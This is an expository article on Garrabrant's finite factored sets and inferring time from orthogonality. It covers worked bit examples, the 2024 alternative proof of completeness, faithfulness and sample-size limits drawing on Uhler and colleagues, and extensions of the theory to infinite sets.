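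In the talk, Garrabrant compared this with what Pearl's method can infer from two binary variables. If K and L are dependent, an arrow from K to L, an arrow from L to K and a common cause all remain possible. If someone supplies M as a third variable, the method can infer arrows from K and M into L, because K and M are independent but become dependent given L, which is the pattern of a collider. Garrabrant's approach doesn't require anyone to think of M in advance, because M is one of the fifteen partitions of the four outcomes.

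Garrabrant also reads the result as a claim about concepts. In a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and these two properties are independent. We could also call the symbol "bleen" if it is either blue and 0 or green and 1, and "grue" if it is either green and 0 or blue and 1. If K is the color, M the number and L the choice between bleen and grue, then K is strictly before L. Garrabrant takes this to formalize the intuition that color is a basic property and grue a derived one.

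### What the data must supply

Suppose someone sends a bit K over a noisy channel, and L is the bit that arrives. The channel flips one bit in four, whichever bit it is, so M records whether the transmission succeeded. If K is 1 with probability 2/5, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Sent, received | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9/20 | 3/20 | 2/20 | 6/20 |

K and M are independent. For example, P(K = 1 and match) = 6/20 = 8/20 · 15/20 = P(K = 1) · P(match). K and L are dependent, and so are L and M. An investigator who sees only the table and records K as orthogonal to M can conclude that the sent bit came before the received bit.

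But three quite different models produce exactly this table.

| Model | Factors and their probabilities | Are K and M orthogonal? | Strict order of K and L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | K is 1 with probability 2/5; M is "match" with probability 3/4 | yes | K before L |
| Reversed | L is 1 with probability 9/20; K's value if L = 1 is 1 with probability 2/3; K's value if L = 0 is 1 with probability 2/11 | no | L before K |
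| Single factor | K ∨ L, with the four probabilities in the table | no | none |

The fundamental theorem supports the entries in N, because a single dependence is enough to rule out orthogonality. K and L are dependent in the table, so they are not orthogonal in any model that could have produced it. We can check this in all three models.

The theorem does not support the entry in O. In the reversed model, K and M are not orthogonal, and they are independent only because 9/20, 2/3 and 2/11 happen to satisfy an equation. In the single-factor model, they are independent because of the four probabilities we chose. From a single distribution, the theorem lets us infer only non-orthogonality, although Garrabrant introduces temporal inference by remarking that the theorem lets us infer orthogonality from probabilities.

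To exclude the reversed and single-factor models, we need faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects an orthogonality in the model that produced them. Completeness makes this assumption more plausible, because it guarantees that K and M would be dependent in the other two models for some other choice of probabilities. It does not rule out that one of those models produced the data with probabilities that happen to make K and M independent.

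Garrabrant and colleagues remark that every distribution on the observable outcomes has a single-factor model, so no data can refute such a model. The single-factor model also shows that dependences alone never imply that one non-constant variable is strictly before another. Suppose a consistent database contains only non-orthogonalities, the entries in N. For each triple (X, Y, Z) in N, X and Y must both vary within at least one part of Z, since otherwise they would be orthogonal given Z in every model. If Ω has a single factor and f is the identity map, this is enough to make them non-orthogonal given Z. The single-factor model therefore fits the database, and in it all non-trivial partitions have the same history. So inferring a strict order between non-constant variables requires at least one orthogonality, and inferring that orthogonality from data requires faithfulness.

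Another reader of the talk pointed out that K and M are independent whenever K and L each have probability 1/2. For example, K could record whether a person's height is above the median, and L whether their age is above the median. L and M are then independent too. As with the uniform distribution on four outcomes, by composition, the two independences can't both be orthogonalities unless M is constant. The contradiction at least shows that faithfulness has failed.

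An order in time can also exist without a corresponding independence. If the channel flips 0s more often than 1s, K and M are dependent unless K is certain, and Example 1 no longer applies, although K still comes first.

Garrabrant suggests that we might infer an order in time even from a distribution with no independences. A model with n binary factors has n free parameters, while an arbitrary distribution on Ω has |Ω| − 1. With three binary factors and five outcomes, for example, the model's distributions lie on a surface of at most three dimensions in a four-dimensional space. Finding the observed distribution on that surface would be evidence for the model. This method, too, requires a preference for models with few free parameters, because the single-factor model fits every distribution.

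### Three bits

Example 2 adds a third bit, V, and uses conditional orthogonality. M still records whether K and L match. The database has six entries:

| Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
|---|---|
| K and M | K and V |
| K and V given L | M and V |
| M and V given L | V and itself given L |

K is therefore strictly before L, and L is strictly before V. We can think of V as the output of a second noisy channel, which transmits L. The graphs K → L → V, K ← L ← V and K ← L → V all have the same d-separations, because L is not a collider in any of them, so we cannot distinguish them using only independences among the three bits. The orthogonality of K and M determines the direction of the arrows.

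For the proof, let H_K, H_L, H_M and H_V be the histories in any model that fits. As in the two-bit example, H_L is the union of H_K and H_M, which share no factor. Neither is empty, because K and M are each non-orthogonal to V. So K is strictly before L.

To place L before V, we first need the history of K given a value of L. Suppose a set C of factors disintegrates the event L = 0 and contains a factor b from H_K, but omits a factor c from H_M. Since b can change K and c can change M, there are two elements that differ only on b and c, both with L = 0. The first has K = 0 and matching bits, and the second has K = 1 and differing bits. If we take the values on C from the first and the rest from the second, we get an element with K = 0 and differing bits. This element has L = 1, so C does not disintegrate the event.

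Any set that disintegrates L = 0 and contains a factor from H_K must therefore contain all of H_M and, by the same argument with K and M exchanged, all of H_K. The history of K given L = 0 is such a set. It is not empty, since K still varies when L = 0, and it lies inside H_L, so it equals H_L. The same holds for L = 1.

The remaining steps are short:

- V is orthogonal to K given L. Once L is fixed, V therefore depends only on factors outside H_L.
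- K and V are not orthogonal, so some factor in H_K can change V. It has no effect on V while L stays the same, so it must act by changing L. For some setting of the factors outside H_L, then, V has one value when L = 0 and another when L = 1.
- Every factor in H_L can change L. With the other factors at that setting, it also changes V, so H_L lies inside H_V.
- V is not constant given L, so its history given some value of L contains a factor outside H_L. This factor is in H_V, so H_V is strictly larger than H_L.

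One of the six entries is redundant. Once L is known, K and M determine each other and have the same history, so if K is orthogonal to V given L, M is too.

Garrabrant shows that the database is consistent by building a model with twelve elements. Its factors are K, M and a third factor with three values: V is 0, V is 1, or V copies L. A reader proposed a smaller model in the comments on the post about inferring time in *Finite Factored Sets*. Its elements are the eight outcomes themselves, its map is the identity, and its factors are K, M and W, where W indicates whether L and V match.

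| Partition | History with twelve elements | History with eight elements |
|---|---|---|
| K | {K} | {K} |
| M | {M} | {M} |
| L | {K, M} | {K, M} |
| V | {K, M, third factor} | {K, M, W} |
| K, given either value of L | {K, M} | {K, M} |
| V, given either value of L | {third factor} | {W} |
| W | {K, M, third factor} | {W} |

The reader had given {K} and {M} as the histories of K and M given L. Garrabrant replied that these were wrong but that the conclusion did not change, and the reader corrected both to {K, M}. Garrabrant added that a history is defined only given a particular value of L and can differ between values.

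As the last row of the table shows, L and W are orthogonal in the eight-element model, where the second channel flips 0s and 1s equally often, but not in the twelve-element model, where the two rates can differ. Both models fit the database, so it does not determine whether L and W are orthogonal, but it does determine the order of K, L and V.

### Is a family of distributions the right object?

In the comments on the 2021 talk, a reader questioned the motivation for the theorem. Conditional independence is a natural property of a single distribution, but orthogonality corresponds to independence across a whole family of distributions generated from mutually independent factors. The reader saw no reason to suppose that observations arise in this way. The reader suggested that the factors might be things someone could control independently, but said they need not vary independently when left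 alone. Product distributions might also be the ones with maximum entropy, but the reader did not see why anyone would want to maximize entropy for every possible choice of the factors' probabilities.

Garrabrant answered that the theorem about d-separation also concerns a family of distributions, and asked what made his version less well motivated. He mostly imagined working with one distribution from the family in "general position", meaning that its parameters satisfy no special equations. He did not have maximum entropy in mind.

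The reader replied that graphs are easier to justify, because people already use probability distributions, and these sometimes have conditional independences that are helpful to picture. The reader suggested that ranking functions of two variables by how natural they are might give the same results without factored sets. K would come before L if some function of both is independent of K, but not independent of K given L, and is more natural than any function that meets this condition with K and L swapped. The reader did not know whether this would work, but thought that something like a ranking was necessary to separate true orthogonality from merely apparent orthogonality.

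The objection is weak as a criticism of the theorem. Assuming independent factors rules out no distribution, since there may be only one factor, and the d-separation theorem has the same form. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the inference. We prefer the channel model to the reversed one because it explains the independence of K and M, while the reversed model only permits it. Garrabrant's appeal to general position states the same preference as an assumption about parameters.

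The reader also compared factored sets with structural equation models, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its causes and some noise. Suppose one equation sets X to 1 and another sets Y equal to X. Intervening to change X then also changes Y. If the second equation instead sets Y to 1, the intervention has no effect on Y. A factored set cannot represent this difference, because X and Y are constants with empty histories in both cases. Garrabrant agreed, and considered this the largest philosophical difference between his framework and Pearl's. In his view, a variable is only the information it carries, so two exact copies must have the same place in time.

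### Decidability and later work

Garrabrant left open whether an algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a given database. There are finitely many models of each size, apart from relabelling, and we can check each one. A search through larger and larger models will therefore eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but it will never end if the order does follow.

An upper bound on the size of the models we need to check, depending only on the size of Ω, would solve the problem. Every larger model would agree about order with some model below the bound. A complete set of rules for proving orders would also be enough, since we could search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. Garrabrant had neither, and as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer.

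Even if the problem is decidable, an algorithm might be too slow to use. In the comments, Garrabrant worried that his framework requires too many checks to be practical, though he thought it could go either way. He suggested a modest change to existing methods for learning graphs, which was to replace one variable in a pair with the exclusive or of the two and test for independence again. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier method of causal discovery that tests functions of variables in this way, but it covers only two binary variables.

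Later work has mostly explained or reformulated the theory. LessWrong's topic page, *Finite Factored Sets*, has listed a post with toy examples by Thomas Kehrenberg (March 2022), an illustrated introduction by Wache (December 2022), and a reformulation by Matthias Mayer, one of Garrabrant's coauthors on the 2024 paper. That paper mentions several possible uses, such as recovering the positions of objects from the pixels of an image, relating the temperature of a gas to the energies of its particles, and interpreting neural networks, but it does not develop the last of these. As of October 2026, no general algorithm for inferring order and no application to real data seems to have appeared.

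Garrabrant returned to counterfactuals in November 2022, in a post called *Counterfactability*. His 2021 paper had already defined a partition as counterfactable if it is the common refinement of the factors in its history. With factors K and L, K is counterfactable but M is not. If the outcome is 01 and we ask what would have happened if the bits had matched, the answer could be 00 or 11. The choice between them does not matter if we care only about a partition W that is orthogonal to K ∨ L given M, such as a noisy copy of M whose noise is a separate factor. Garrabrant then calls M counterfactable relative to W.

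## 2024: a second proof, and how many distributions must be checked

To infer an order in time from data, we have to infer an orthogonality from the single distribution that produced the data, but the 2021 theorem requires all product distributions. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Magdalena Wache, Matthias Mayer, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell showed that a small region of product distributions is enough. Their paper also includes a new proof of the theorem, by Mayer.

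### Relevant factors

The new proof starts with events. For events x and z, let h(x | z) be the history, given z, of the partition that records only whether the outcome is in x. Any partition X is the common refinement of such two-part partitions, one for each part of X. By the formula for joint histories, h(X | z) is therefore the union of the sets h(x | z). So X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when h(x | z) and h(y | z) have no factor in common for any parts x, y and z. To prove completeness, it is enough to show that if

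P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

in every product distribution, then h(x | z) and h(y | z) have no factor in common.

A factor b is relevant to x given z if changing only the probabilities of b's parts can change P(x | z). More precisely, b is relevant if two product distributions P and Q exist that differ only in b, both give z positive probability, and have P(x | z) ≠ Q(x | z).

For the two bits, with p = P(K = 1) and q = P(L = 1),

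P(K = 0 | match) = (1 − p)(1 − q) / ((1 − p)(1 − q) + pq).

Changing either p or q changes this probability, so both factors are relevant. With no condition, P(K = 0) is 1 − p, so only K is relevant. These two sets of relevant factors are the histories we found earlier, {K, L} and {K}.

A factor can be relevant even if changing it often has no effect. When q = 1/2, the bits match with probability 1/2 whatever p is. But when q = 1/4, raising p from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the probability of a match from 1/2 to 3/8, so K is relevant to whether the bits match.

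The proof has two parts. The first shows that if x and y are independent given z in every product distribution, then no factor is relevant to both. The second shows that the factors relevant to an event are exactly those in its history.

### Why no factor is relevant to both events

Suppose P and Q are product distributions that differ only in the factor b, and both give z positive probability. Their average, (P + Q)/2, is also a product distribution, because averaging changes only the probabilities of b's parts. Sampling from it is equivalent to secretly tossing a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then sampling from the chosen distribution. If the choice affected the chances of both x and y given z, it would make x and y dependent given z, just as two tosses of a coin of unknown bias are dependent.

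To see this in the equations, write out independence under the average and multiply both sides by 4:

(P(x ∩ z) + Q(x ∩ z)) · (P(y ∩ z) + Q(y ∩ z)) = (P(x ∩ y ∩ z) + Q(x ∩ y ∩ z)) · (P(z) + Q(z)).

When we multiply out, the terms that involve only P cancel, because x and y are independent given z under P. The terms that involve only Q cancel for the same reason. Dividing the rest by P(z) · Q(z) and using independence under P and Q once more gives

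(P(x | z) − Q(x | z)) · (P(y | z) − Q(y | z)) = 0.

So changing b from its probabilities under P to those under Q can affect x or y, but not both.

One pair of distributions might still affect x while another pair affects y. To rule this out, suppose P(x | z) ≠ Q(x | z). By continuity, the same is true of every pair close enough to P and Q, so none of these pairs affects y. Now take any other pair P′ and Q′ that differ only in b and give z positive probability. Move each factor's probabilities in a straight line from P to P′, and from Q to Q′. Let Pₜ and Qₜ be the product distributions a fraction t of the way along. The expression

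Pₜ(y ∩ z) · Qₜ(z) − Qₜ(y ∩ z) · Pₜ(z)

is a polynomial in t. It is zero for all small enough t, since Pₜ and Qₜ are then close to P and Q. A polynomial with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so it is also zero at t = 1, which means that P′(y | z) = Q′(y | z). The factor b is therefore irrelevant to y.

### Why the relevant factors form the history

One direction has a short proof. Let C be the history of x given z. In the proof of soundness, P(x ∩ z) was αδ and P(z) was γδ, so P(x | z) = α/γ. Both α and γ depend only on the factors in C, so P(x | z) does too.

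For the other direction, let H be the set of relevant factors and J the set of irrelevant ones. We need to show that H disintegrates z and determines, within z, whether the outcome is in x. The history is the smallest set with these properties, so it must then lie inside H.

- Changing several factors in J at once does not change P(x | z), as long as z has positive probability before and after. We can change them one at a time, passing through distributions that give every part of the factors in J positive probability, so that z never drops to probability zero along the way.
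- In particular, we can fix the values of all the factors in J. P(x | z) then becomes the probability of x given both z and those values. Since it has not changed, x is independent of the values on J given z. This holds in every product distribution.
- Let y be the event that the factors in J have some particular values. We have just shown that x and y are independent given z in every product distribution, so no factor is relevant to both. The factors in H are therefore irrelevant to y. Repeating the previous step with y in place of x shows that y is independent of the values on H given z.
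- So, given z, the values on H are independent of the values on J. Choose a product distribution that gives every outcome positive probability. If some values on H are possible in z, and so are some values on J, independence gives the combination positive probability, so it also occurs in z. This means that H disintegrates z.
- Take an outcome in x ∩ z and replace its values on J with any others that occur in z. The new outcome is in z because H disintegrates z. Now compare the distribution that makes the old outcome certain with the one that makes the new outcome certain. Both are product distributions, and they differ only in irrelevant factors, so x has the same probability, 1, in both. The new outcome is therefore in x, so H determines x within z.

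The history of x given z is therefore the set of factors relevant to x. Since no factor is relevant to both x and y, their histories given z have no factor in common, which completes the proof.

The 2021 proof needs the theorem that polynomials in many variables factor in only one way, while Mayer's proof needs only that a non-zero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. The 2021 proof has the advantage of showing how to compute a history, by factoring the characteristic polynomial of z. Mayer's proof explains what a history means for probabilities without mentioning disintegration.

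It also suggests an experiment in which someone biases one factor and leaves the others alone. If the frequency of x among the outcomes in z changes, that factor is in the history of x given z. If the frequency stays the same, the factor may still be in the history, because the effect can vanish at certain probabilities of the other factors, such as q = 1/2.

### From a graph to a factored set

Garrabrant and colleagues connect their theorem with the one on d-separation by turning a graph into a factored set, as in the model of two tosses of an unknown coin. Each factor gives the value a node would take if its parents had particular values.

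The simplest graph with an arrow is K → L, where K and L are bits. K has no parents, so it needs one factor. L needs two: L₀, the value L takes if K = 0, and L₁, the value if K = 1. The factored set has eight elements, but an observer sees only K and L. Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that L₀ and L₁ are 1.

| Observed K and L | Elements, written as K, L₀, L₁ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | (1 − p)(1 − q₀) |
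| 01 | 010, 011 | (1 − p)q₀ |
| 10 | 100, 110 | p(1 − q₁) |
| 11 | 101, 111 | pq₁ |

The same numbers p, q₀ and q₁ specify a Bayesian network on this graph. The history of K is {K} and the history of L is {K, L₀, L₁}, so K is strictly before L and the two are not orthogonal. K and L are independent only if q₀ = q₁ or K is certain.

In general, the product distributions on the factored set produce exactly the distributions that fit the graph. This correspondence isn't one-to-one when some values of the parents have probability zero, although Garrabrant and colleagues claim that it is. If K is certain to be 0, for example, q₁ doesn't affect the distribution of K and L, so many product distributions produce the same one. The argument for d-separation still holds, because it only needs each distribution that fits the graph to come from at least one product distribution.

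Let X, Y and Z be disjoint sets of nodes. By the fundamental theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z in the factored set if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. To derive the 1988 theorem, we also need X and Y to be orthogonal given Z exactly when Z d-separates them. The 2024 paper proves this step using the d-separation theorem itself, so the derivation as printed is circular. The paper mentions that a direct proof is possible but does not give one.

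We can fill the gap with results from earlier sections. Suppose first that Z d-separates X from Y. Given the values of its parents, a node depends on just one of its own factors, while the nodes before it depend only on their own factors. Each node is therefore orthogonal to the earlier ones given its parents. By the semigraphoid axioms, every d-separation in the graph is then an orthogonality, so X and Y are orthogonal given Z.

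Now suppose that Z does not d-separate X from Y, so that some path between them is active. By a lemma in Meek, we can choose the path so that separate chains of arrows lead from its colliders down to Z. Ignore all other arrows and give the nodes these values:

- A node on the path with no incoming arrow is a fair bit.
- A node with one incoming arrow copies its parent.
- A collider is the exclusive or of its two parents, so it is 0 when they match.
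- Every other node is always 0.

If all the nodes in Z are 0, so are all the colliders, and the bits on either side of each collider match. The two ends of the path must therefore match, although each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. This makes X and Y dependent given Z, so by soundness they are not orthogonal.

This argument proves that d-separation is complete for variables with finitely many values, without using the fundamental theorem. The fundamental theorem also covers functions of the nodes, such as whether K and L match.

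### A small region is enough

The product distributions on a factored set form a space with one dimension for each free number. For the two bits, this space is the unit square of points (p, q). A set of product distributions is open if, for each distribution in the set, all product distributions close enough to it are also in the set.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set of product distributions, they are orthogonal given Z. They call this strong completeness. The proof again uses a straight line, moving each factor's probabilities from those of a distribution Q in the open set toward those of an arbitrary product distribution P. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in the fraction of the distance covered, with degree at most twice the number of factors. This polynomial is zero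 near Q, inside the open set, so it is zero all the way to P. Independence therefore holds in every product distribution, and the fundamental theorem gives orthogonality.

Independence at infinitely many distributions does not always imply orthogonality. K and M are independent at every point of the line q = 1/2, but they are not orthogonal. The line contains no open set, because moving q slightly away from 1/2 leaves the line.

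However, a well-chosen finite set of distributions is enough. The probability of an event has degree at most 1 in each free number, so the difference between the two sides of the independence equation has degree at most 2 in each. A polynomial like this is zero everywhere if it is zero on a grid with three values for each number, so with d free numbers, 3ᵈ distributions are enough. For the two bits, p and q could each be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives nine distributions. K and M are independent in the three with q = 1/2 and dependent in the other six.

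### Almost every product distribution is faithful

Checking one randomly chosen distribution is almost always enough. Suppose X and Y are not orthogonal given Z. By the fundamental theorem, at least one of the difference polynomials is not zero everywhere. Every product distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z is a root of that polynomial, and the set of roots of a non-zero polynomial has volume zero. In one dimension there are only finitely many roots, and in two dimensions they form curves and isolated points.

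A finite set has finitely many partitions, so there are finitely many triples (X, Y, Z). A union of finitely many sets of volume zero also has volume zero. So almost every product distribution (all but a set of volume zero) is faithful, meaning that for every triple, X and Y are independent given Z exactly when they are orthogonal given Z.

For the two bits, we can list the exceptions among distributions that give all four outcomes positive probability. Under such a distribution, two events that are neither empty nor the whole set can be independent only if each contains two outcomes and they share exactly one. This leaves three pairs of partitions to check. K and L are orthogonal, K and M are independent only if q = 1/2, and L and M are independent only if p = 1/2. Conditioning on an event with two or three outcomes creates no further exceptions. So if both bits are biased and neither is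 certain, the distribution is faithful to all 3,375 triples.

Meek's 1995 result for graphs rests on the same argument. It covers sets of nodes, while the result for factored sets also covers functions of them. Meek uses "strong completeness" differently from Garrabrant and colleagues, to mean that a single distribution can violate every independence that the graph does not imply. So if "X is independent of Y, or X is independent of W" holds in every distribution on a graph, the graph implies at least one of the two. The same is true of orthogonality, since a faithful product distribution violates every independence that is not an orthogonality.

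"Almost every" always refers to a particular factorization. Consider again the factored set for K → L. K and M are independent there if K is certain or if

q₀ + q₁ = 1,

which means that a noisy channel from K to L flips 0s and 1s equally often. This equation defines a surface of volume zero in the space of p, q₀ and q₁. If the factors are K and M instead, K and M are independent in every product distribution. So the same independence has probability zero under one model and probability one under the other.

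The result can therefore help us infer which model is right. Suppose we consider both models possible and have a smooth distribution over the parameters of each. If we learn that K and M are exactly independent and that neither is certain, we should be sure that the factors are K and M. The volume-zero result follows from the fundamental theorem, but we have to assume that the distributions are smooth and that the right model is among those we considered.

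### Independence by design

Parameters that people choose deliberately need not come from a smooth distribution. In encryption, designers make the key uniformly random so that the encrypted text is independent of the message and reveals nothing about it. The faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of coincidental independence.

Let K be a bit of the message, L a bit of the key, and M the encrypted bit. An investigator who assumed faithfulness and tested only K and M for independence would conclude that the message bit and the encrypted bit came first and the key bit was derived from them. After testing K and L as well, the investigator could tell from composition that at least one of the two independences was a coincidence, but not which one.

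Fair coins and fair dice are similar, since their makers aim for equal probabilities. In all these cases, a reasonable person would give q = 1/2 a positive probability in advance, so the argument from volume no longer applies.

### Near-exceptions and sample size

Real coins are never perfectly fair, which may make exact coincidences rare, but an investigator with a finite sample can't distinguish them from near ones. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.49, the two sides of the independence equation for K and M differ by only 0.005. Both variables have variance 0.25, so their correlation is 0.005/0.25 = 0.02.

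A standard test of independence at the 5% level wrongly reports a dependence in one out of twenty samples when there is none. To detect a small correlation ρ with 80% power, meaning in four out of five samples, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / ρ² ≈ 7.85 / ρ²

observations. When p = 0.5, the correlation of K and M has size |1 − 2q|, which gives the following sample sizes.

| q | Size of the correlation | Observations needed |
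|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | about 200 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | about 800 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | about 20,000 |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | about 2 million |

With 1,000 observations and q = 0.49, the test would detect the dependence only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, an investigator who took the lack of evidence for dependence to mean independence would record K and M as orthogonal and draw the wrong conclusion about time.

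The exceptions are two lines of zero area in the unit square, but the near-exceptions form strips around them with positive area. The strips widen where the other bit is almost certain. If p and q are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, there is about a 3 percent chance that K and M have a correlation of size 0.02 or less, and the same is true of L and M. So about 6 percent of the square lies close enough to an exception that 20,000 observations would often miss a dependence.

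### How common near-exceptions are in graphs

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues studied this problem for graphs with normally distributed variables in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012). Each variable in their models is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise with variance 1. The weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

Their first example has three variables, with V₂ = aV₁ + noise and V₃ = bV₁ + cV₂ + noise. Arrows join all three pairs, so there are no d-separations. But V₁ and V₃ have covariance b + ac, which is zero if the direct effect b cancels the indirect effect ac. Each pair of variables gives two such equations, one with conditioning on the third variable and one without, for six in total. Each equation defines a surface in the cube of possible weights. The surfaces have no volume, but they curve through the cube, and a large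 share of the cube's points lie near at least one of them.

To measure that share, Uhler and colleagues use a stronger assumption, strong-faithfulness. It requires that whenever the graph does not d-separate two variables given a conditioning set, their partial correlation given that set is larger in absolute value than a chosen threshold λ. They generated 10,000 random graphs with random weights for each setting and counted how often this assumption failed. The table shows their approximate results for ten variables with an average of two neighbors each, next to the sample sizes from the formula above.

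| Threshold λ | Share of models that violate strong-faithfulness | Observations needed to detect a correlation of size λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 800 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 80,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 8 million |

So about 70 percent of these small, sparse models contain at least one dependence that a test could easily miss, even with 8 million observations. The share was higher for graphs with more variables or more arrows.

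The shape of the graph makes a large difference. In a tree with m nodes, there are m − 1 arrows, and strong-faithfulness fails if any weight has size λ or less. This happens with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ⁻¹,

which is about 9 percent for ten nodes and λ = 0.01. Uhler and colleagues give lower bounds of the same form for other graphs, with larger exponents because effects along different paths can cancel. For ten nodes in a single cycle, ignoring the direction of the arrows, the bound is about 37 percent. For a graph in which two nodes are each joined to the other eight, it is over 99.9 percent. These two bounds combine the possible cancellations as if they were independent events, which the proof does not justify, but in the graph with two central nodes the simulations agree closely with the bound.

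Weak effects explain only some of the failures of strong-faithfulness. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weights close to zero, failures became much less common in trees and somewhat less common in cycles. Excluding them made hardly any difference in the graph with two central nodes, because several strong effects can still cancel.

These failures matter for the PC algorithm, a widely used method that learns graphs by testing conditional independences. For any fixed faithful distribution, the algorithm finds the right class of graphs if the sample is large enough. But no single sample size works for all faithful distributions, since some are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones. Likewise, for every q other than 1/2, a large enough sample of the bits is enough to detect the dependence between K and M, but the required size grows without limit as q approaches 1/2.

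The PC algorithm does not need full strong-faithfulness, because it doesn't test every pair under every condition. Uhler and colleagues repeated their simulations with a weaker requirement that is essentially necessary for the algorithm to work, and the failure rates fell only slightly. The exact rates also depend on the weights being drawn uniformly. Failures would be more common if the weights were concentrated near zero, and rarer if they were concentrated near −1 and 1.

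In the example with three variables, if we knew their order in advance, we could test directly whether each weight is zero, and cancellations would not mislead us. Garrabrant's method can't assume the order, because its purpose is to infer it. The method also covers every partition of the outcomes, and each additional triple that is not orthogonal adds another set of exceptions with near-exceptions around it. The numerical failure rates for normal variables do not apply to factored sets, but the geometry is the same.

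One response is to make a weaker assumption and draw fewer conclusions. Uhler and colleagues mention a proposal called k-triangle-faithfulness, which is weaker than strong-faithfulness but still allows reliable inference about some features of a graph. For other features, the method returns "undecidable". *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) adapts Uhler and colleagues' approach to bound how often this weaker assumption fails in linear models with normal noise.

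Another line of work drops the restriction to distributions with finitely many parameters. Volume can then no longer measure how rare the exceptions are, so *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) measures closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. It proves that the faithful distributions are open and dense among all those that obey a graph's d-separations. This means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution has a neighborhood with no unfaithful ones. The theorem does not give the neighborhood's size, so it provides no sample size either.

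## From finite to infinite sets: the 2021 conjecture and the later theorems

The 2021 theorem applies only to finite sets, so it does not cover variables with a continuous range, such as temperature or position. Garrabrant wanted to remove this restriction partly because of possible applications in physics. In Pearl's graphs, time moves in steps from parent to child. Structural time has no parent relation, only one like that between ancestor and descendant, and we can look for further variables between any two. Garrabrant hoped this would make factored sets suitable for continuous time.

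### Where the proof needs finiteness

Garrabrant admitted that he had assumed finiteness more often than he needed to. But two steps in his argument depend on it.

- To show that a smallest history exists, Garrabrant intersects sets of factors two at a time. This covers any finite number of sets, but infinitely many factors can give infinitely many sets to intersect.
- For an infinite event, the characteristic polynomial becomes an infinite sum, and with infinitely many factors each term is an infinite product too. The theorem that polynomials factor in only one way does not apply to such expressions.

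An infinite set can have finitely many factors. For example, each point of the plane has two coordinates. Garrabrant calls such a factored set finite-dimensional. Smallest histories still exist in this case because there are only finitely many sets of factors, but the polynomial proof of the fundamental theorem fails. He conjectured that the theorem still holds for every finite-dimensional factored set.

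The conjecture leaves open what conditional independence should mean when Z has infinitely many parts. If we keep the product form of the definition and require it for each measurable part separately, the conjecture follows from the finite theorem. The soundness calculation is unchanged. For completeness, suppose a factor b belongs to the histories of both X and Y given some part z. Every set C of factors that omits b then fails one of the two requirements for X, and two elements of z show the failure, and likewise for Y. Since there are finitely many sets C, finitely many elements show all the failures. We then keep only the values that these elements take on each factor, adding a second value where there is only one. This leaves a finite factored set in which b still belongs to both histories. By the finite theorem, X and Y are dependent given Z in some product distribution on this smaller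 set, which is also a product distribution on the original one.

### Infinitely many coin flips

Garrabrant did not expect the theorem to extend to infinitely many factors. In his suspected counterexample, each element is an infinite sequence of coin flips, and each flip is a factor. The variable X records whether all the flips are heads, and Y records whether they are all tails.

Changing a single flip in the all-heads sequence gives a sequence outside the event "all heads". A set of flips that determines X must therefore contain every flip, and the same is true of Y, so the two histories are identical.

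Let pₙ be the probability that flip n is heads. In a product distribution,

P(all heads) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …

P(all tails) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · (1 − p₃) · …

An infinite product of probabilities is positive only if none of them is zero and the amounts by which they fall short of 1 have a finite sum. If flip n lands heads with probability pₙ, these amounts are 1 − pₙ for "all heads" and pₙ for "all tails". The two amounts for each flip add up to 1, so the two sums cannot both be finite, and at least one of the events has probability zero. For example, if pₙ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, "all heads" has probability of about 0.29 and "all tails" has probability zero.

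An event of probability zero is independent of every event, so X and Y are independent in every product distribution, although they share every factor. Completeness therefore fails for any definition of orthogonality under which X and Y are not orthogonal.

With finitely many flips, the two events can be dependent, because both can have positive probability but they cannot happen together. The dependence weakens as the number of flips grows. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the product of the two probabilities is at most 4⁻ⁿ for n flips, which is less than one in a million for ten flips and zero in the limit.

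### Three candidate definitions

A second example from Garrabrant's paper shows that a smallest history may not exist. Let Z record whether the number of heads is finite. We can determine Z if we ignore finitely many flips, but not if we ignore infinitely many, because those flips could all be heads or all be tails. So a set of flips determines Z exactly when it omits only finitely many flips. No flip belongs to all of these sets, so their intersection is empty, but the empty set does not determine Z.

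Garrabrant considered three ways to define orthogonality without relying on a smallest set:

- X and Y are orthogonal if there are two disjoint sets of factors, one that determines X and one that determines Y.
- The history of X is the intersection of all the sets that determine X, even if the intersection itself does not. X and Y are orthogonal if their histories are disjoint.
- X and Y are orthogonal if we can merge the factors into finitely many groups, treat each group as a single factor, and find that X and Y are orthogonal in the resulting factored set.

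| Definition | "All heads" and "all tails" | Z and itself |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint determining sets | not orthogonal | not orthogonal |
| Intersection of determining sets | not orthogonal | orthogonal |
| Finitely many groups | not orthogonal | not orthogonal |

Both pairs are independent in every product distribution. For Z, this follows from Kolmogorov's zero–one law, by which an event has probability 0 or 1 if the flips are independent and changing finitely many of them never affects whether the event happens. Z is therefore constant with probability 1, and so independent of itself. Garrabrant found it odd that a partition with two parts should be orthogonal to itself, but thought this might be an advantage of the second definition because it fits the zero–one law.

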